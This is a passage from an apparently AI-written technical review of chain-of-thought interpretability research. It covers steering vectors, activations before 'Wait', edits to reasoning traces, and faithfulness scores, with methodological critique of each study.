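d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro measured accuracy instead, which requires no such judge. They queried a model a second time with an added instruction to wait and reconsider. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with 50,574 wrong answers becoming right and 23,500 right answers becoming wrong. A fresh attempt alone would not be expected to raise the average, so the second query must have given the model something useful. That could have been the instruction to reconsider or just more text to work with, and a neutral instruction would have helped to separate the two. In any case, a useful prompt from outside says little about why a model writes "Wait" on its own.

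### Activations before the word

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, searched for an internal state that comes before backtracking, the point at which a trace abandons its current approach. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4o marked the places where its traces backtracked. The researchers averaged the activations shortly before those places and subtracted the average over the traces in general:

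v = (average before backtracking) − (overall average).

The most effective direction came from layer 10, about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began. This is usually the start of the preceding sentence, so the model had not yet written "Wait". Adding v to the model's activations made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often.

They then ran the original Llama model, which had no reasoning training, on the same traces and computed a direction from its activations. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, and the base model's direction worked about as well at making the reasoning model backtrack. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represented something relevant, and that reasoning training connected it to backtracking.

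This is consistent with the history of the word in OLMo-3. Training on traces may not have to create a new internal state if it can attach "Wait" to an existing one. The direction also doesn't simply make the word more likely as the next token. When the researchers passed the base model's direction directly to the output layer, it did not favour "wait" or "but".

It is less clear what the direction represents. The base model was only reading, so the direction must reflect something about the text before a change of course. That could be an error or a lack of progress, but it could also be a typical phrasing, such as the end of a tentative suggestion. The direction is a poor detector of backtracking, since it was active in many places where the model did not backtrack and absent in some where it did. Random noise also increased the use of "Wait", though by less. Ward and colleagues suggest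 that the direction is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking.

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, found a mixture of states in the same model. They used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that covers two models at once, and estimated how much each of its 32,768 features contributed to the probability of "wait" just before the word appeared. They examined the 50 features that raised this probability most and the 50 that lowered it most. Strengthening many of the first group soon made the model write "WaitWait…", so these features seem to do little more than produce the word. Strengthening some of the second group made the model return to the start of the problem or repeat that it didn't know something. They observed these effects on a single problem about prime numbers, and repeating that it doesn't know something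 barely counts as reasoning. When they steered the model with four of the features on 100 MATH-500 problems, accuracy stayed close to the original 81% for three and fell to 61% for the fourth.

### Can an inherited word report a real change?

People also learn the word "wait" from others, and they can still use it to report that they have noticed something. A model that learns the word by imitation can come to use it in the same way. In training traces, "Wait" often follows a mistake, so a network that detects mistakes will predict the word better than one that doesn't. Depending on its training, a model may learn only that the word is common after results, or it may also learn to distinguish wrong results from right ones. The injected-error test indicates that OLMo-3 learned to make this distinction to some extent, but its many false alarms suggest that it also writes "Wait" partly because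 the word is common after results. This mixture could also explain why, in the studies of early answers, turning points were more common in less confident traces, but words like "wait" were about as common after the answer had stabilised as before.

Kou and colleagues connected errors to the word "Wait" but did not measure activations, while Ward and colleagues connected an activation to the word but did not show that it responds to errors. The equation puzzles could be used to test whether an error changes the model's activations and whether that change makes "Wait" more likely. A sentence such as "C = 3, so B = 6" can be right or wrong depending on the question, so a researcher can compare the activations at the sentence's final digit in the two cases. If they contain a representation of the error, copying it from the wrong case into the correct one should make "Wait" more likely, and removing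 it from the wrong case should make the word less likely. A random change of the same size should have neither effect.

The researcher could then ban "Wait" and repeat the test. If the copied state still made the model recalculate B, it would represent something like a detected error, which the model usually expresses with "Wait". If it instead made the model write "Hmm" or "Actually" without recalculating anything, it would be a state for producing a certain kind of phrase. The test would also have to work on mistakes the model made itself.

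## Does changing the internal state change the reasoning?

Researchers can intervene in a chain of thought by editing the text and checking whether the answer changes, or by editing the activations while leaving the existing text alone. The two interventions are hard to separate, because new text produces new activations, and altered activations usually lead the model to write something different.

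### Four ways to edit a trace

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for experiments that edit a model's written reasoning. They ran four tests on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model, using eight multiple-choice tasks. The model's chains of thought on these tasks averaged only four sentences.

| Edit | What it tests |
|---|---|
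| Cut the chain short and ask for an answer | Whether the model had already settled on its answer |
| Insert a mistake, then let the model continue | Whether the model uses what it has written |
| Reword the start, then let the model continue | Whether the wording carries hidden information |
| Replace the chain with rows of dots | Whether extra tokens are enough to help |

The effects of the first two edits varied widely by task. When the researchers inserted a mistake, the answer changed about 52% of the time on algebra problems but only 7% on easy school science questions, averaged over the places where they inserted it. In one algebra problem, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. When the chain said 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%.

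Rewording the chain of thought hardly changed accuracy, and filler dots did not raise it. Dots allow only parallel computation, so the second result doesn't rule out a benefit from serial computation. The rewording test could also have missed a private code in the wording, because the model wrote the rest of the chain itself and could have restored the code in later sentences.

The chain's text mattered most when the model could not solve the task without it. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a chain more often than the larger model did. But on a set of logic questions, the chain often changed the larger model's answer while raising accuracy by only one point.

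### Sentences that redirect a trace

These tests measure whether the chain matters as a whole. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) instead measured the influence of individual sentences in 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The traces averaged 144 sentences and covered ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

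For each sentence Sᵢ, they had the model continue the trace 100 times with the sentence in place. They also had it continue 100 times from just before the sentence, so that it wrote a new one, Tᵢ, and kept the runs in which Tᵢ had a different meaning. The importance of the sentence is

D_KL[p(answer | Tᵢ) ‖ p(answer | Sᵢ)],

where D_KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is 0 if they are identical.

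In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counted four bits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which is only three bits, so the answer is 19. Sentence 13 of the model's reasoning introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal, and the share of continuations that ended correctly rose sharply. Forcing an answer at that point would not have revealed this improvement, because the model had not yet done the conversion and its forced answers were all wrong.

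Across the 20 traces, calculations looked most important when measured with forced answers, but sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt looked more important when measured with resampling. A calculation may be necessary but follow almost automatically from the plan before it. A distilled Llama model showed a similar pattern.

The design also gives unusually good evidence that the text affects the answer. Both sets of continuations start from the same text and therefore from the same activations. If their answers differ systematically, the cause must be the sentence the model sampled. Before sentence 13, the internal state made a conversion to decimal more or less likely but did not determine whether the model would do it.

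A sentence can redirect a trace without improving it. On a problem about counting digits in page numbers, the model got 89, one less than the correct answer, and wrote, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." This sentence raised the probability of each of five later sentences, most of them checks, by 25 to 32 percentage points. The trace still ended with a wrong answer.

Bogdan and colleagues also intervened inside the model. They blocked all attention to one sentence, leaving the text unchanged, and measured how much the predictions for later words changed. The results agreed only loosely with those from resampling (average rank correlation 0.20), partly because blocking attention isolates direct effects. The team then disabled 512 of the model's 1,920 attention heads, choosing those that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. Accuracy fell from 64% to 28%, whereas it fell to 37%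 when they disabled other heads in the same layers, chosen mostly at random. The model does seem to depend on attending to particular sentences, although disabling a quarter of its heads greatly reduces accuracy whichever ones are chosen.

### A causal score for each step

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, proposed a score that is cheaper to compute. They add or subtract up to 3 from the numbers in a step, or delete the step if it has no numbers, and force an answer immediately afterwards. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. If P is the model's confidence in the answer that it gives after the full trace, the score is

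TTS = ½(|P(step intact) − P(step altered)| with earlier steps intact + |P(step intact) − P(step altered)| with earlier steps altered).

The second condition matters for steps that back up earlier ones. Suppose a trace has already worked out that B = 5 and then checks the sum. With invented confidences, the result might be:

| Earlier steps | Check intact | Check altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
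| Intact | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Altered | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

The score is (0.02 + 0.40)/2 = 0.21. The model uses the check when the earlier steps are wrong, although the first row alone would have made the check look useless.

Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is at most 0.005. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. For a 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model on AIME, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. In a summary of an earlier version of the work, Zhao, Sun and colleagues reported that 12% of the distilled Qwen model's checking steps were decorative, as were 21% of a small Nemotron model's.

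These percentages probably overstate how much of the text the models ignore, because the score has the same weakness that Bogdan and colleagues found in forced answers. If step 3 of a long trace calculates a number that step 60 needs, a model forced to answer after step 3 will probably fail whether the number is right or wrong. Its confidence in the eventual answer is then near zero in all four conditions, so the score is near zero too. This may be one reason later steps score higher on average.

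A pruning test offers some support for the score. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super's traces left accuracy close to its original level, whereas removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. But another model, described earlier, also did well after half of its tokens were removed at random, so random removal would be a more demanding comparison. Fine-tuning a smaller Nemotron model on 300 pruned traces kept its MATH accuracy at 88% and shortened its reasoning from 732 tokens to 488. This is a reduction of a third, although the paper reports it as 66%.

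### A direction for relying on a step

Zhao and colleagues also used the scores to compute a "TrueThinking" direction for intervening on activations. They averaged the activations at the last token of steps that scored at least 0.9 and subtracted the corresponding average for steps that scored zero. Adding this direction to the activations over a step should make the model rely more on that step, and subtracting it should have the opposite effect.

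The researchers tested this with altered steps. In the engagement test, the model had answered correctly despite a wrong number, and they added the direction to see whether the answer became wrong. In the disengagement test, the wrong number had misled the model, and they subtracted the direction to see whether the answer became right. The table gives the share of answers that flipped on MATH, using a direction from a different benchmark and the best layer for each method.

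| Model | Engagement: direction (%) | Engagement: random vector (%) | Disengagement: direction (%) | Disengagement: random vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 49.8 | 2.0 | 69.2 | 30.2 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 14.0 | 5.0 | 54.2 | 47.9 |
| Nemotron 1.5B | 59.5 | 21.5 | 56.3 | 44.6 |

The paper describes the disengagement effects as far stronger than those of random vectors, but this is clearly true only of Qwen. Disturbing a misleading step in almost any way seems to help the model ignore it. The engagement results stand out more from the random baseline, but the test counts any wrong answer as a success, so a direction that specifically disrupted the model would also pass. The evidence would be more convincing if the new answers followed from the altered numbers.

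In a harder test, the model ignored a correct check and followed earlier mistakes. Adding the direction over the check corrected up to 51% of these cases. Comparison with a random vector is important here too, because random vectors corrected between 21% and 77% of the answers in the various disengagement tests.

Despite these doubts, the design has a major advantage. The trace stays the same and the model answers at once, so the direction can't work by making the model write more or choose different words. It seems to change how much the model reads from the text. Adding the direction raised attention to the step by an average of 193%, and subtracting it lowered attention by 32%. If this is how it works, the direction is an internal control over the use of a written store, which fits the text-as-store account as well as it fits Wang's H1.

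### Steering in place of a prompt

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, tried to replace the instruction to think step by step by strengthening SAE features inside the model. They looked for features whose activation at the start of the response differed between a step-by-step prompt and a prompt that asked for the answer without explanation. They kept those that raised accuracy on GSM8K training problems when strengthened. They then strengthened one to ten of these features, depending on the model, at the first step of generation only.

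| Model | Direct: accuracy (%) / tokens | Steered: accuracy (%) / tokens | Step-by-step prompt: accuracy (%) / tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 / 17 | 73.3 / 83 | 79.3 / 234 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7 / 12 | 88.8 / 53 | 96.1 / 268 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 7.9 / 14 | 60.6 / 357 | 59.7 / 400 |
| Qwen3 4B | 34.5 / 32 | 60.0 / 141 | 61.1 / 421 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.4 / 6 | 74.0 / 243 | 78.1 / 193 |
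| Gemma 3 12B | 18.2 / 5 | 70.9 / 101 | 92.7 / 181 |

Steering raised accuracy on the GSM8K test questions by 26 to 66 points, but it also made the models write 4 to 40 times as much. In an example from Llama 8B, it changed the most likely first token from an answer-like one, such as "$" or "16", to "Let". The models were still writing a chain of thought, but without being prompted to. The paper's new title therefore describes these results better than its earlier one, *Reasoning Beyond Chain-of-Thought*.

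He et al. showed that the choice of feature matters. Changing random features from the same layer left Llama 8B's accuracy at 26%. The chosen feature was also less active when a prompt asked the model to restate the problem using words such as "First" and "Therefore" but without calculating. This is evidence that the feature doesn't just detect those words. It could still be a feature for beginning a worked solution, because the prompt didn't allow one.

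The researchers interpret the feature as a signal for entering a reasoning mode, not as a measure of the quality of the reasoning. Two more results fit this interpretation. Steering after the first step had little effect, and the feature's strength did not predict whether an answer was right.

The results of their suppression test are harder to explain by response length. They gave Qwen3-4B the step-by-step prompt and subtracted the contribution of 25 features throughout the response. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, while average length rose from 421 tokens to 479. On a logic task, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 62.8%, with somewhat shorter responses. But the researchers did not compare this with removing 25 random features, and subtracting that much from every forward pass might damage the model in ways unrelated to reasoning.

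The prompted baseline may also be too low. With the step-by-step prompt, both Qwen models averaged between 508 and 510 tokens on GPQA-Diamond, with very little variation, and scored below the 25% expected from guessing. This suggests that a limit of about 512 tokens cut off most responses. If the same limit applied on GSM8K, it would have hurt the prompted responses more than the steered ones, which are shorter, and made steering look closer to prompting than it is.

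### Borrowing a reasoning model's timing

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) steered base models repeatedly during a response. For each of nine pairs of a base model and its reasoning version, they trained a very small SAE to sort the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories. They then trained one steering vector per category to make the base model's next word more like the reasoning model's.

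In the resulting hybrid, both models process the text, and the base model writes it. Where they disagree about the next token, the SAE reads the category from the reasoning model's activations. The system adds the matching vector to the base model, at a strength that a small network predicts. The measure of success is

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base).

On GSM8K, the 32-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 97.2%, its base model 69.5% and the hybrid 95.5%, so the hybrid recovered about 94% of the gap between the other two. On MATH-500 it recovered 60%. Recovery averaged 76% across three benchmarks for four models trained purely by reinforcement learning. For four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the paper reports 11%, but this matches the average for only two of the benchmarks. The average over all three is about 8%.

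The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation adds new ones. They acknowledge that their vectors may just be worse at capturing what distillation changes. The distilled hybrids needed steering on 12% to 24% of tokens, compared with 5% to 12% for the others, so the base models' outputs differed more often from those of the distilled models. Some of those differences could reflect the teacher's style.

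Venhoff and colleagues tested their method's parts on two pairs, for which the full method recovered about 77% of the gap.

| Change to the method | Recovery, 1.5B and 32B pairs |
|---|---|
| Random category | 20% to 28% |
| Random vectors of the same size | −28% and −13% |
| Random positions | −8% and 28% |

These controls make a general disturbance an unlikely explanation. The vectors also can't work just by adding "Wait", because Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B almost never writes it. But the hybrid has access to a fully trained reasoning model at every token. If the base model is about to write a wrong digit, the difference between the two models' predictions signals a possible error, and pushing the base model away from its first choice may be enough to correct it. That might explain why even random categories recovered some of the gap.

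### Why a steering effect is ambiguous

Steering along a direction can improve accuracy even if the direction doesn't represent reasoning. It may make the model adopt the style of a worked solution, write more, or continue when it would otherwise have stopped, and the extra text gives the model somewhere to store results. For example, *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference (2025)* reports that steering Gemma 2 9B with an average activation difference gave 58.7% accuracy on GSM8K by consistently making the model write "First", and that prompting it with that word worked about as well. Ma and colleagues gave a similar reason for not relying on steering to show what a feature represents.

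The gains from patching single states, steering along an ideal trajectory and transplanting regimes are ambiguous in the same way.

A simple test of He and colleagues' result would be to leave the activations alone and start each response with "Let". If accuracy rose as much as it did with steering, the feature would have done no more than choose the first word. A more general test would be to remove any statement of the answer from the text a steered model wrote, then have the unsteered model answer immediately from what remains. If the two models were equally accurate, the text would account for the whole effect. If the steered model did better from the same text and with the same number of tokens, its activations would have contributed something beyond the text.

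The strongest evidence that the model uses an internal state would be a specific change in its answer when that state is changed. In the equation puzzle, a researcher could leave "B = 5" in the text but replace the upper-layer activations at the 5 with those from a puzzle in which B is 7. If the model then wrote "A = 8" instead of "A = 6", neither style nor length could explain the change.

Few of these studies kept the amount of computation equal across the conditions they compared. Zhao and colleagues came closest, because they fixed the trace and had the model answer immediately. The suppression test kept length roughly equal on GSM8K, but the main steering experiments in the same paper did not. Venhoff and colleagues gave every model the same limit of 2,048 tokens, but the models may still have written different amounts.

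### Text or activations?

Steering a model's internal state and corrupting its written reasoning can both change accuracy greatly, but the size of the change is weak evidence of where the reasoning happens. A steered model may become more accurate only because it writes out a solution, and a model given a corrupted trace may just copy a wrong final line.

Text edits have changed answers more predictably than activation edits have. For example, changing a written carry could change the model's product exactly as the arithmetic requires. Changing numbers before the commitment boundary also altered many answers, but it is unclear whether the new answers followed from the new numbers. The clearest case of an activation edit predictably changing an answer comes from the small network that had learned to calculate without writing. In ordinary models, activation edits have mainly affected whether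 the model starts a solution, what kind of sentence it writes next, or how much it relies on a written step. This evidence suggests that the text is more likely than the activations to carry particular results from one step to the next, and that the activations control how the model produces and uses that text.

The comparison favours activations in one respect, because researchers usually search for the layer, feature and strength that have the most effect but alter text more or less at random. Searching for the most damaging change to a sentence might produce much larger effects.

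*Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps (2025)* trains the model to forget what a reasoning step states. After forgetting certain steps, models wrote reasoning that supported a different answer. The paper takes this as confirmation that the models had used those steps internally. But forgetting a fact could change the answer whether the model had used the fact through its written reasoning or had only recalled it from its weights.

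Wang compared both kinds of edit with matched budgets, but only on short traces and without a common scale for measuring the two kinds of damage.
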